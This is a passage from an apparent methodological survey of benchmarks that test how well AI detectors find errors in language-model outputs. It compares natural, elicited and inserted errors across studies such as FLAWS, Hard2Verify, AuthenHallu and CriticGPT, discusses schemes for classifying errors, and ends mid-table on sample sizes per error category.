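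An easier benchmark can hide such failures. ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark, consists mostly of questions with a single short answer, and its responses come from weaker models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score reasoning steps, had a balanced F1 of 78.3 at finding the first wrong step on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The benchmarks differ in more than difficulty, so harder errors cannot explain the whole drop. Still, a builder who used only ProcessBench would have had little reason to doubt that detector on olympiad proofs.

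Later results on Hard2Verify are much stronger. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran the small model GPT-5.4 mini up to eight times on each proof, using the original Hard2Verify prompt, and flagged a step if any run did. This found around 90% of the wrong steps. They found a similar share of the errors, with fewer false flags, by rewriting each proof as self-contained blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checking the blocks separately.

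The 90% is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 79%, because pooling several runs can only raise recall and tends to lower precision. Still, a user who can tolerate false flags no longer seems to need a very large model to find the errors in Hard2Verify.

For research mathematics, even hiring experts may not be enough, since few people can check a given proof. Barkallah and colleagues used checks that other people had already made. One of their new sets contains 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later disclosed. The other draws on expert referees' reports and contains only 16 AI-written proofs, with 24 errors.

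Using already disclosed mistakes as reference labels saves most of the labelling cost, but the labels are incomplete. A detector that finds a real but undisclosed mistake in a published paper appears to have raised a false alarm. The papers are also mostly human work, so their errors may differ from those a response model makes.

### Leaving out the strongest models

For their optimization benchmark, Li and colleagues instead kept problems that experts could certify and chose response models that still failed on them, which ruled out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They say that both models can still fail on harder optimization problems, such as those in MIPLIB-NL, but that experts would find these much harder to certify and label in large numbers.

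The thirteen models they did use had error shares ranging from 15% for Kimi-K2.5 to 87% for Qwen3-4b. Together they produced 2,084 faulty outputs out of 6,292, or 33%. Qwen3-4b, a very small model, contributed 419 of the faulty outputs and Kimi-K2.5 only 72. Nearly all of Qwen3-4b's faulty outputs had errors in the solver code, which were rare in Kimi-K2.5's. A detector's overall score on the pooled set therefore depends much more on how well it catches a small model's coding errors than on how well it catches the better models' mistakes.

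Hard2Verify provides some evidence that this matters. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all best at catching errors in responses by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three response models. If that pattern holds elsewhere, scores on weak models' errors will overstate how well a detector catches strong models' errors.

Using weaker models to write the responses is reasonable if the detector is meant to check weaker models, and many companies run small ones. Otherwise, a builder should report scores for each response model separately. Readers can then see whether recall falls as the response model improves, although a trend across old models is only a guide to what will happen with a new one.

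### Removing the easy errors

A builder who inserts errors into sound texts doesn't have to wait for a model to fail, but many inserted errors are too obvious to be useful. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, therefore generated far more errors than they needed and filtered them by difficulty. They started from 623 machine-learning papers accepted at a 2025 conference and used two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, separately. Each model went through the following steps, with a fresh copy of the model for each check:

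1. The model lists the paper's main claims.
2. For each claim, it rewrites one or more passages so as to undermine the claim, and explains the error.
3. A fresh copy discards changes that introduce no real error.
4. A fresh copy estimates whether a model reviewing the paper would find the error more than about 20% of the time, and discards it if so.
5. A program inserts the change, unless the passage to be replaced has no close match in the paper.
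6. A fresh copy reads the altered paper, knowing that someone has tried to break a claim, and returns up to ten suspect passages. If one of them matches the error, the researchers discard it.

| Errors remaining | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After the validity check (step 3) | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| After the estimate of difficulty (step 4) | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| After the text match (step 5) | 2,971 | 1,358 |
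| After the attempt at detection (step 6) | 1,560 | 632 |
| In the benchmark | 448 | 265 |

The last row is smaller because some altered papers failed to compile and Xi and colleagues kept at most one error per paper from each model. This left 713 altered papers.

The surviving errors were difficult for detectors from late 2025. Each detector received the altered paper as a PDF and could return up to ten passages, ranked by seriousness. GPT-5's list included the inserted error for 39.1% of the papers, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1's for 35.2%, Grok 4's for 23.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's for 21.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's for 19.8%. When only the top-ranked passage counted, all five scored between 5% and 9%. Every paper contains an inserted error, so these scores measure recall but not the false-positive rate.

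Whether an error survived the filter depended partly on luck. GPT-5 missed all of the benchmark's GPT-5 errors in step 6 but found 31% of them in the final test. Its answers vary from run to run, and the final test also used a more lenient rule for matching passages.

The errors can be subtle, as in a published example based on a paper about groups of reviewers who collude by bidding to review each other's work. In the original paper, a bid doubles a reviewer's match score for a paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the text so that a bid adds only 0.1 to the score. Its stated rationale was that this effect is too weak to support the claim that colluders can secure up to 30% of the papers they want. When used as a detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the change, while Grok 4 put the passage sixth in its list of suspected errors.

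Whether this is an objective error is debatable. Adding 0.1 is a possible way to design a matching system, and a reader would have to rerun the assignment to know whether colluders could still reach 30%. Human annotators judged 110 of 118 sampled insertions (93%) to be valid errors. Most of the others restated an assumption or pointed out a limitation that the paper already had.

Filtering by difficulty can make this problem worse, because no detector can find an error that isn't there. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inserted "errors" are not errors. If the filter removes 90% of the genuine errors but none of the false ones, 990 genuine and 100 false ones remain, and the share of wrong labels rises from 1% to about 9%. The 93% figure suggests that the effect was not drastic in FLAWS, but a builder should have people check validity after filtering, since an earlier check would underestimate the share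 of wrong labels in the final benchmark.

The filter also changed the mix of errors in the set. GPT-5 generated 2,186 valid implementation errors, such as a mismatch between a paper's stated method and its actual experiment. Only 4% of them (96) survived step 4, compared with about a quarter of the errors in assumptions and proofs. Implementation errors fell from 24% of GPT-5's valid errors before filtering to 6% of its errors in the benchmark.

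That does not show that implementation errors are easy to find. Step 4 relies on a model's judgment of difficulty, and the two models' judgments differed sharply, with Gemini 2.5 Pro keeping 90% of its own implementation errors at that step. The models may have written different errors, or GPT-5 may have been too quick to discard this type. A builder could find out by testing detectors on a random sample of the discarded errors.

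### How these benchmarks age

A benchmark can become less informative as models change, even if its labels are correct. ReaLMistake tests whether a detector can find mistakes made by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, but it is a less direct test of finding a current model's mistakes, which may be rarer and subtler. Detectors also improve, as the 2026 results on Hard2Verify show. Once all good detectors score close to 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them.

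Another risk is that later models may train on the published material. Xi and colleagues chose papers first posted after January 2025 so that most detectors wouldn't have trained on them, but the stated cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was March 2025. A detector that has seen the original paper might notice an altered formula from memory, without following the argument. Hard2Verify is less exposed to one form of this problem, because a detector that knows the official answer to a proof question still has to find the wrong step in a different proof. This doesn't help if the labelled responses themselves end up in training data.

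FLAWS is the easiest of these benchmarks to renew, since its pipeline needs only new papers and new models. But only 5% of GPT-5's errors passed filtering and compilation, and Xi and colleagues describe the process as resource-intensive. Renewing ReaLMistake or Hard2Verify would mean paying annotators again, and the builder may first have to make the tasks harder.

Scores on a new edition also can't be compared directly with old ones. If a detector finds 39% of the errors in one edition and 30% in the next, it may have got worse, or the newer filter may have let through harder errors. The builder can distinguish these causes by running a few unchanged detectors on both editions, but only while those models remain available.

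## Natural, elicited and inserted errors

A detector that finds the errors inserted into the FLAWS papers may still miss the ones that models make by accident. A benchmark builder therefore has to decide where the errors come from, and that choice affects what the scores mean.

Belikova and Rykov call this origin a benchmark's *provenance*. They classify benchmarks as natural, semi-natural or synthetic, categories that correspond closely to natural, elicited and inserted errors.

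| Source | How the error gets into the response | Example | What the builder gains | What suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | A model makes it on a task as users would set it | RAGTruth: models answer from retrieved documents, and annotators look for errors afterwards | Errors close to those of real use | The builder cannot control how many errors there are or of what kind, and both vary between models |
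| Elicited (semi-natural) | A model makes it on a task or under conditions chosen to make errors likely | PsiloQA: the model answers without the text it needs | Many genuine model errors | The set contains too many of the failures that the conditions provoke |
| Inserted (synthetic) | A person, a program or a model writes it deliberately | FAVA-Bench: controlled factual errors added to text | A known place and type for each error | The errors reflect the method of insertion and may carry traces of it |

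Errors made in response to real user requests are not fully natural if the requests were selected for difficulty. *HaluEval-Wild* takes its queries from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with language models, and uses Alpaca, an early open model, to filter for the challenging ones. The models' mistakes are genuine, but difficult requests are much more common in the benchmark than in ordinary use, so Belikova and Rykov class it as semi-natural.

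Errors that models make on altered inputs are harder to classify. FaithEval gives models source texts that are inconsistent, lack the answer or contradict the facts. Belikova and Rykov call the benchmark synthetic because its builders constructed those texts, but a model's wrong answer is still its own mistake. Error detectors judge the response, so in a benchmark for them these errors are better described as elicited.

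### Where ReaLMistake fits

ReaLMistake's errors are elicited. Kamoi and colleagues describe them as "objective, realistic, and diverse errors made by LLMs", and the claim of realism is partly right. GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B made every mistake without being told to, so the errors appear in the models' own wording and reasoning, with no signs that an editor changed a sentence.

The tasks are less realistic because the builders designed them to make failure likely, for example by planting false details in questions. The set therefore contains many more cases of a model overlooking a false premise than ordinary use would produce.

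*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025), which introduces the AuthenHallu benchmark, uses a stricter standard for natural data. Under its definition, an interaction is *simulated* if researchers collect or write the queries and then have models respond. That makes ReaLMistake simulated, along with many datasets that other researchers would call natural.

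### AuthenHallu: errors from real conversations

Ren and colleagues started from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of one million conversations between people and language models from April to August 2023. They narrowed it down as follows:

1. They kept English dialogues with exactly two questions and two responses, and removed duplicates, incomplete dialogues, dialogues with redacted names and those that a moderation tool had marked as unsafe. They also dropped dialogues with queries shorter than 3 words or longer than 156. About 48,000 dialogues remained.
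2. They grouped the queries by topic with a clustering program and removed the groups about writing stories or code, which they considered hard to judge objectively. About 25,600 dialogues remained.
3. They took 400 dialogues, in proportion to the size of each group, choosing those nearest to the group's centre.

Three annotators independently labelled the same 200 dialogues, and the lead annotator settled disagreements. One annotator then labelled the other 200 alone. Of the 800 responses, 251 (31.4%) contained an error. Annotators classed 157 of these as conflicts with fact, 85 as conflicts with the user's request and 9 as conflicts with the context, which includes contradictions within a response. Error shares were highest for mathematics and for dates and calendars, at 60% each. The responses come from 25 models of 2023 or earlier, so these shares don't indicate how often current models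 make errors.

Even this set differs from ordinary use. The second step removed nearly half of the remaining dialogues, including most of the coding dialogues. Choosing dialogues near the centre of each group also favours typical queries over unusual ones. Some users seem to have been testing the models. For example, one published query is a version of the well-known bat-and-ball price puzzle, which few people would need a model to solve.

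The larger problem with natural requests is that they are hard to label, because users don't state the rules by which a response counts as wrong. In another published item, a user asks how to make amphetamine and the model describes the drug instead. The annotators marked this as an error because the response didn't answer the question, but others might call it a reasonable way to avoid giving instructions. On the 200 shared dialogues, Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) was 0.591, which Ren and colleagues describe as moderate agreement.

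They then tested six openly available models as detectors. The table shows the best model by F1, the best by recall, and the weakest.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 63.3 | 64.5 | 63.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53.9 | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.0 | 27.9 | 38.5 |

Majority votes among three or five models did not beat Qwen-3-32B's F1, probably because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Showing detectors the first exchange when they judged the second response raised Qwen-3-32B's F1 by 0.4 points but lowered the F1 of the other five models.

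Ren and colleagues conclude that the detectors are not good enough for real use, but disagreement about the labels may explain part of the shortfall. When they scored one annotator's labels against another's, the average F1 was 73.8. This figure is based on half the data, with labels from before adjudication, so it isn't a strict ceiling. But it suggests that a detector would have trouble scoring far above the seventies without learning the lead annotator's habits.

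### OpenAI's comparison of bugs in code

Belikova and Rykov warn that results on synthetic data may not carry over to natural errors, but they report no experiment that tests this. Four other studies used both inserted and unintentional errors.

The oldest study, OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), examined reviews of Python code written by ChatGPT. For the inserted set, paid contractors added subtle bugs to the code and described each one as if they had found it in a code review. They also had to check that a model acting as critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although this rule was not strictly enforced. The natural set contained ChatGPT's own bugs. During ordinary labelling of ChatGPT's responses, a rater had given each answer in this set a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

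Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience then reviewed code from both sets, spending about 50 minutes on each piece. Their reviews of code with inserted bugs were less often comprehensive, so these bugs were harder for people to catch. The inserted bugs were also more severe on average.

The way each set was selected helps to explain the result. A person had already caught every natural bug, as McAleese and colleagues point out, and the contractors had designed the inserted ones so that a critic would miss them. The comparison leaves out the bugs that ChatGPT made and no rater noticed, which are the ones a user most needs a detector to find.

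In the same study, OpenAI trained a critic, CriticGPT, mostly on code with inserted bugs. Relative to ChatGPT, one version of CriticGPT did better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. But critics trained without any inserted bugs did worse on both kinds of bug. Training on inserted errors therefore partly improved detection of natural ones, at least for the models of 2024.

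### Contradictions and real mistakes in research papers

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, found a difference in the other direction. They took 257 papers by human researchers from five artificial intelligence conferences and had a model map each paper's claims, evidence and methods as a network. A model then rewrote passages at different distances from the main claims so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. This produced 1,164 altered papers with one contradiction each.

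Four automated reviewing systems wrote reviews, and a separate model judged whether any review identified the contradiction. The researchers' own system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. Detection rates were generally lower for contradictions further from the main claims.

The same systems then reviewed papers withdrawn from a public archive because of a real mistake. The judge compared each review with the comment explaining the withdrawal, first counting only exact matches and then also accepting similar criticisms.

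| Reviewing system | Exact match | Similar criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues' system | 16.1% | 26.1% |
| AI Reviewer | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| AgentReview | 5.7% | 18.5% |
| LLM-Review | 2.4% | 5.2% |

All four systems did worse on these papers than on the inserted contradictions, but the papers differ in more than the source of their errors. The withdrawn papers are mostly theoretical mathematics and physics, whereas the systems were designed for machine-learning papers. The comments can also be vague. One mentions only a flaw in Lemma 9. A review questioned the proof of that lemma, but the judge rejected the review because the match wasn't exact. The looser rule was meant to deal with such cases, but the rates remained low under it.

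### Corrections in a Japanese newspaper

Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, compared inserted and real errors within one kind of writing. They classified 234 published corrections to articles in the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei*, then wrote programs to imitate the common types by replacing words. A program might swap one place name for another, change a date or turn tons into tens of thousands of tons. The test set contained 1,100 altered articles and 100 unaltered ones. A smaller set contained 147 real errors that could be fixed by replacing a word.

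GPT-5.4 saw six worked examples and had to pick out the faulty text, without access to outside sources.

| GPT-5.4's F1 | Inserted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out the faulty words | 52.0 | 16.9 |
| Picking out the faulty sentences | 43.8 | 10.6 |

Scores on the real errors were between a quarter and a third of those on the inserted ones. This is a fairer comparison than the one with withdrawn papers, since all the articles come from the same newspaper and the real set excludes errors that rewording alone can't fix. The mix of error types still differed, and the real errors had already got past the newspaper's checks.

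Some real errors are also almost impossible to find by reading. One correction changed a company's capital from 30 million yen to 35 million, and either figure would look normal. GPT-5.4 did best on inserted errors that clashed with the surrounding text. It also did relatively well on wrong units and wrong numbers of digits, which often produce absurd quantities.

The newspaper results don't transfer directly to model responses, because people and models make different mistakes. Of the 234 newspaper corrections, 49 (about a fifth) involve a wrong Japanese character with the same sound as the right one, a wrong number of digits, or a wrong unit or period. Iwamoto and colleagues looked for these types among 620 errors from two hallucination benchmarks and found only one case. A builder therefore can't use newspaper corrections as a ready-made set of natural model errors.

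### Both kinds of error on the same problems

The best-matched design is in the optimisation benchmark by Li and colleagues, which has three parts built from the same 484 problems:

- 484 clean reference solutions, validated by experts
- 1,266 altered copies of these solutions, each with one inserted error of a known type
- the 6,292 model outputs that experts reviewed, which serve as the natural set

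The comparison used two detectors running on the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2. One reads the problem, the mathematics and the code in a single call. The other, OptArgus, sends them to specialist agents for different kinds of error and then merges their findings.

| Test | Single call | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: share of solutions with no finding reported | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| Inserted: top finding names the right family of error | 72.3% | 76.7% |
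| Inserted: top finding names the exact type of error | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| Natural: F1 for whether the output contains an error | 52.1 | 61.7 |

OptArgus's 76.7% on inserted errors and its F1 of 61.7 on natural errors measure different things, so the gap between them does not show how much performance drops on natural errors. Every item in the inserted set contains an error, and the score depends on whether the detector classifies it correctly. F1 on the natural set also depends on how often the detector flags the two thirds of outputs that are correct. Using the same measure on both sets, such as the share of faulty items flagged, would have allowed a direct comparison.

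OptArgus did better on all three parts, so the inserted errors ranked the two detectors in the same order as the natural ones. This only mildly supports using inserted errors to compare detectors, because the rankings of two methods, one of them designed alongside the benchmark, could easily agree by chance.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Inserted errors were harder to detect than other errors in OpenAI's study but easier in the two studies of human writing. Much of this disagreement may come from how the researchers obtained the other errors.

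| Study | Who wrote the text | Who or what inserted errors | How the other errors came to light | Inserted errors compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | ChatGPT | Contractors, trying to evade a critic | A rater noticed them in routine labelling | Harder for people |
| Teo and colleagues | Researchers | A model | Comments explained why papers were withdrawn | Easier for reviewing systems, but in a different field |
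| Iwamoto and colleagues | Journalists | Programs that replace words | The newspaper published corrections | Easier for GPT-5.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Thirteen models, for the natural set | The benchmark's builders | Experts checked every output | Unknown, because the measures differ |

A rater working through many responses tends to notice the obvious bugs, so OpenAI's natural set was probably easier than ChatGPT's mistakes as a whole. Authors, and often other readers, have already missed the errors in published articles and papers, which makes those sets harder than average. So no fixed adjustment can convert a score on inserted errors into a score on natural ones.

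Only Li and colleagues avoided this kind of selection, by having experts check every output instead of relying on errors that someone had happened to find. A benchmark builder can do the same at lower cost by checking every response in a random sample.

### The case for inserting errors, and the reply

The main advantage of inserting errors is that the builder knows exactly what is wrong. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed much more on whether a critique had caught a known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. A builder who knows where the error is can also check whether a detector flagged a response for the right reason, which isn't possible with a binary label alone.

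Inserting errors also lets the builder balance error types that occur at very different rates in practice. In the 6,292 natural outputs that Li and colleagues collected, experts found 1,126 with errors in the variables but only 92 with errors in the objective, the quantity to be maximised or minimised. At that rate, a builder would have to label about 34,000 outputs to find 500 natural examples of errors in the objective.

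Benchmark builders can also pair each altered text with its original. If a detector passes the original and flags the altered copy, the inserted change is very likely the reason. With natural errors, faulty and correct responses usually also differ in length, topic and difficulty, so it is harder to tell what caused a flag.

However, an altered passage may stand out for reasons unrelated to the error. People who rated 50 of Teo and colleagues' contradictions found that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences and 8% sounded obviously machine-written. When Iwamoto and colleagues checked their inserted errors by hand, they found 75 that a reader could detect from bad grammar or the replaced word alone, and 30 cases with no factual error.

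Teo and colleagues respond that such traces should make a benchmark easier, so a poor score still counts against a detector. This is fair, but a detector might earn a high score by noticing clumsy edits rather than finding errors.

A builder can check whether inserting errors leaves traces by training a classifier to tell altered texts from untouched ones. McAleese and colleagues did this with their code and found that small models struggled, which suggests that the edits left no easily detected traces. Larger models did better, but they may have been recognising the bugs themselves, so this result alone does not show that the benchmark is flawed.

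The supposedly clean texts can also contain unnoticed errors. OpenAI ran its critic on ChatGPT training responses that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. People then reviewed the responses in which the critic reported a problem, with its critiques available. In 24% of these cases, they found that the critique identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second annotator gave "flawless" responses a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

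Both figures misstate the true rate of hidden errors. The 24% seems to cover only responses that the critic had flagged, and persuasive but mistaken critiques may have swayed some reviewers. The 6% excludes errors that both annotators overlooked. But even at 6%, a perfect detector would appear to have a 6% false-positive rate on "clean" responses. Unnoticed errors also distort the results on altered texts, because a detector can get credit for flagging one of them while missing the inserted error.

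### Diagnosing with inserted errors and scoring on natural ones

These strengths and weaknesses suggest using the two sources for different purposes. Inserted errors can show which types of mistake a detector misses, while natural errors are needed to estimate how well it works in practice. A builder could proceed as follows:

1. **Collect the natural set first.** Draw responses at random from the intended use, or from tasks as close to it as the need for objective labels allows. Label every response in the sample, including those that no detector flags, and publish the number of requests removed at each filtering step.
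2. **Choose clean texts for insertion.** Take responses that annotators judged correct and have another person search them for errors, perhaps with a model's critique to hand. Using the same response model for both sets keeps the style and subject matter similar.
3. **Insert one error at a time.** Record its place, its type and the reason it is wrong. Have someone who didn't write the error confirm that it breaks a stated rule.
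4. **Edit the clean copies too.** Reword a sentence in each without changing its meaning. Signs of editing will then appear in both versions, and a detector cannot use them to find the faulty one.
5. **Run every detector on both sets with the same prompt and the same measures.** Recall and the false-positive rate are suitable, because each can be calculated separately for each set.

The main result should come from the natural set, even if it is small. With 100 natural errors, a detector that finds 40 has a recall of 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 31% to 50%. Thousands of inserted errors would give a narrower interval, but it would be for recall on inserted errors. If there are too few natural errors even for an estimate this imprecise, the builder can add errors elicited the way ReaLMistake does and report them separately as elicited errors.

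Results for inserted errors belong in a separate table, broken down by error type. If a detector finds 90% of inserted arithmetic errors but 20% of inserted false premises, its developers know to work on false premises, and they can check whether it also misses them in the natural set.

Pooling the two sets would hide how well a detector finds natural errors, which is the most important result. If a detector finds 700 of 1,000 inserted errors and 60 of 200 natural ones, its pooled recall is 63%, although it misses 70% of the natural errors. The builder could raise the pooled recall further by inserting more errors, without changing the detector.

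## Covering different kinds of error

Suppose a benchmark contains 160 arithmetic slips and 40 omissions. A detector that finds 90% of the slips and 10% of the omissions finds 148 of the 200 errors, a recall of 74%. A detector that finds 74% of each kind has the same overall recall, but would be far more useful to someone checking for missing content.

A detector can find most errors of one kind and miss most of another. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) reports recall by type for a detector that compares a response with its source text. The detector found 76% to 83% of the text that models had added without support, but only 16% to 18% of the text that conflicted with the source. Its overall recall works out at about 66%, which doesn't show this gap. The paper's tentative explanation is that unsupported additions contain information absent from the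 source, so they look unlike anything in it. A contradiction may reuse the source's own words and change only one.

### Three ways of dividing errors

A builder can report such gaps only if each error is labeled by kind. ReaLMistake's four criteria classify errors by which part of the model's work failed.

*RAGTruth* (2024), a set of responses based on supplied documents, classifies errors by how they relate to those documents. A *conflict* contradicts the documents or shifts their meaning, and *baseless* information has no support in them. Both types can be evident or subtle. A wrong number is an evident conflict. Changing "advised" to "ordered" would be a subtle one, because the new word has different implications.

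*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) classifies errors by which part of a statement is wrong. The main types are errors in the predicate (the action or relation), the entities involved, and circumstances such as time and place. Other types cover faulty references, faulty links between statements, bad grammar, and information that isn't in the article.

The table applies all three schemes to an invented source: "Ana Ruiz inspected the bridge in May and recommended a limit of 18 tonnes. The mayor, Tom Bell, accepted it." The user has asked for a summary that includes the weight limit.

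| Error in the summary | Part of the work that failed | Relation to the evidence | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz inspected the bridge in March | Context-faithfulness | Conflict | Circumstance |
| Bell recommended the limit | Context-faithfulness | Conflict | Entity |
| Ruiz opposed the limit | Context-faithfulness | Conflict | Predicate |
| Bell accepted the limit that he had recommended | Context-faithfulness | Conflict | Faulty reference |
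| The bridge opened in 1931 | Context-faithfulness | Baseless | Out of article |
| The summary leaves out the weight limit | Instruction-following | None | None |

The omission doesn't fit the last two schemes, because they classify only statements in the response. ReaLMistake's scheme covers it, but in the same category as a summary that is too long. A benchmark builder who wants to know whether detectors notice omissions has to add a separate category for them.

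Classifying errors by the part of the work that failed helps a developer decide what a detector needs. If the detector misses errors of knowledge, for example, a search tool might help. But annotators see the error and not its cause, so they may not be able to tell whether a wrong date came from careless reading or faulty memory.

Classifying errors by their relation to the evidence is most useful for systems that answer from retrieved documents, where a developer needs to know whether a detector catches contradictions as well as additions. It cannot classify a mistake in a proof that has no source text. Classifying errors by form shows which parts of a sentence a detector overlooks and is convenient for programs that insert errors, but it doesn't show much about how serious an error is.

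The schemes also overlap. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (2024) notes that FRANK's out-of-article type generally corresponds to an extrinsic error, one that the source cannot confirm. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) lists thirteen names for error types in earlier work, including "predicate", "relation" and "event". It replaces them with unified types that combine an error's grammatical form with its relation to the source. In an "intrinsic-predicate" error, for example, the summary's main verb misrepresents wording from the source.

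Dividing errors into more types leaves fewer examples of each. *FRSUM* (2022), a study of summarization, merged three of FRANK's types (faulty references, faulty links and bad grammar) into "other" because they were rare. Annotators also tend to agree less about an error's type than about whether there is an error. For a benchmark with binary labels, a few broad categories and a separate tag for omissions are a sensible start, and the builder can split a category later if it proves large.

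### Kind of error and kind of task

Kamoi and colleagues designed each ReaLMistake task around reasoning correctness and one other criterion. The table shows the share of responses with each kind of error, first for GPT-4 and then for Llama 2 70B. It omits errors that annotators recorded outside a task's two criteria.

| Task | Reasoning errors | Errors on the task's other criterion | Any error |
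|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing mathematics problems | 25.0%, 51.2% | Instruction-following: 57.1%, 67.5% | 62.1%, 80.0% |
| Checking claims against evidence | 25.7%, 56.9% | Context-faithfulness: 45.0%, 45.6% | 62.9%, 80.6% |
| Classifying questions as answerable | 22.1%, 48.1% | Parameterized knowledge: 40.7%, 48.1% | 62.1%, 81.2% |

Reasoning was the only design criterion shared by all three tasks. If a detector misses most context-faithfulness errors, we cannot tell from the benchmark whether the cause is the kind of error or the long inputs and detailed claims of the verification task.

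Kamoi and colleagues report recall by task rather than by category of error, and the pattern across tasks depends heavily on the detector. All three detectors in the next table judged GPT-4's responses.

| Detector | Mathematics | Claims against evidence | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 48.0% | 6.8% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35.9% | 38.6% | 26.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 75.3% | 83.2% | 79.3% |

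Claude 3 Opus lacked GPT-4's strength in mathematics and did slightly better on checking claims than on mathematics, so neither task was harder for both models. Llama 2's high recall came from flagging most responses, whether or not they contained an error.

When a response contains more than one kind of error, a binary label also doesn't show which one the detector noticed. In the mathematics task, 35 of GPT-4's 140 responses had a reasoning error and 80 broke an instruction, but only 87 contained any error. At least 28 responses must therefore have had both kinds, which leaves at most seven with a reasoning error alone. *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (2025), which collects 304,865 wrong solutions, raises a related objection to studies that record only the first error in a solution, because they overlook later ones.

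A builder can avoid much of this confusion by including each important kind of error in at least two tasks. For example, a verification task could set checkable rules about format, so that instruction-following errors occur in it as well as in a mathematics task. If a detector finds 60% of those errors in one task and 20% in the other, the task clearly affects detection. The builder can also record every error in a response and report recall separately for responses with only one kind of error.

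### Filling rare categories with inserted errors

Some kinds of error rarely occur in a natural sample. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could mark the wrong words in long image captions. Gemini 3 Pro captioned 1,000 images, 200 each from software screens, nature photographs, charts, films and posters. Annotators corrected the captions, and the differences between the two versions showed where the errors were.

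The annotators found errors in about 1,700 places. Wang and colleagues sorted these into ten types, such as number, colour, spatial relation and misread text. Only eight errors concerned the scene and one concerned the camera, so any detector's recall on camera errors must be either 0% or 100%.

To fill the gaps, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash insert errors of all ten types into the corrected captions. GPT-5.2 then read each caption without the image and tried to spot the inserted errors. The researchers removed the ones it found and used its findings to guide another attempt. After two rounds, the set had 86 scene errors and 92 camera errors.

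Inserting more errors revealed a weakness that the natural set could not have shown. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 69% of the wrong words in the inserted scene errors but only 17% in the camera errors, and no tested model exceeded 33% on camera errors. This would matter little when checking Gemini 3 Pro's captions if one error in 1,700 is typical, but it could matter for a response model that describes camera angles more often.

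The inserted errors were much easier to detect overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 0.66 on them and 0.12 on the real ones. The models still ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for F1, where 1 means an identical order. Wang and colleagues take this as support for using inserted errors to compare models.

Rankings of error types carried over less well from inserted errors to real ones. Misread text was the easiest type for Gemini 3.1 Pro on both sets. But the model found 73% of the wrong words in inserted colour errors, its second-best result on that set, and only 11% in real colour errors, its worst. A detector's strengths and weaknesses may therefore differ between inserted and real errors.

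The natural errors also have the same problem as ReaLMistake, because their types depend on the images. Spatial errors were most common in film and poster captions, misread text was most common in captions of screens and charts, and wrong colours and objects were most common in captions of nature photographs.

### One hundred errors in ten papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The errors came from a list of 62 types, covering statistics, causal claims, whether a measure captures what it should, and whether a result generalizes. The first set was too easy to detect, so Litvak made harder errors by deleting text as well as altering it. One deletion removed the explanation of how a study had calculated its main measure.

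The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the errors, and the weakest, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and about having reported all measures and exclusions.

Litvak concludes that all the systems struggle with omissions, but reports no separate recall for them, so the evidence is mainly those seven cases. The deletions were also included to make the test harder, so the result is partly by design. It is debatable whether a missing statement about preregistration is an objective error, because many sound papers have none. A written rule requiring the statement would make its absence an objective error.

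Here too, systems with similar totals had different strengths. Refine.ink, another commercial tool, caught 57 errors and Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59. Refine.ink was among the best at catching errors of method, statistics and internal consistency, but among the weakest on causal claims, incomplete reporting and generalization. Of all the systems, it also caught the most errors that the best model missed. Litvak did not measure false positives. A language model decided whether each review comment matched a planted error, and only some of its decisions were spot-checked.

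With 62 types and 100 errors, each type had fewer than two errors on average. That is enough to reveal a possible blind spot but far too little to measure recall for each type.

### How many errors each category needs

If a detector finds half of the *n* errors in a category, the 95% margin of error on its recall is roughly:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

| Errors in each category | Margin on one category's recall | Margin on the difference between two categories |
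|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 points | 28 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 20 points |
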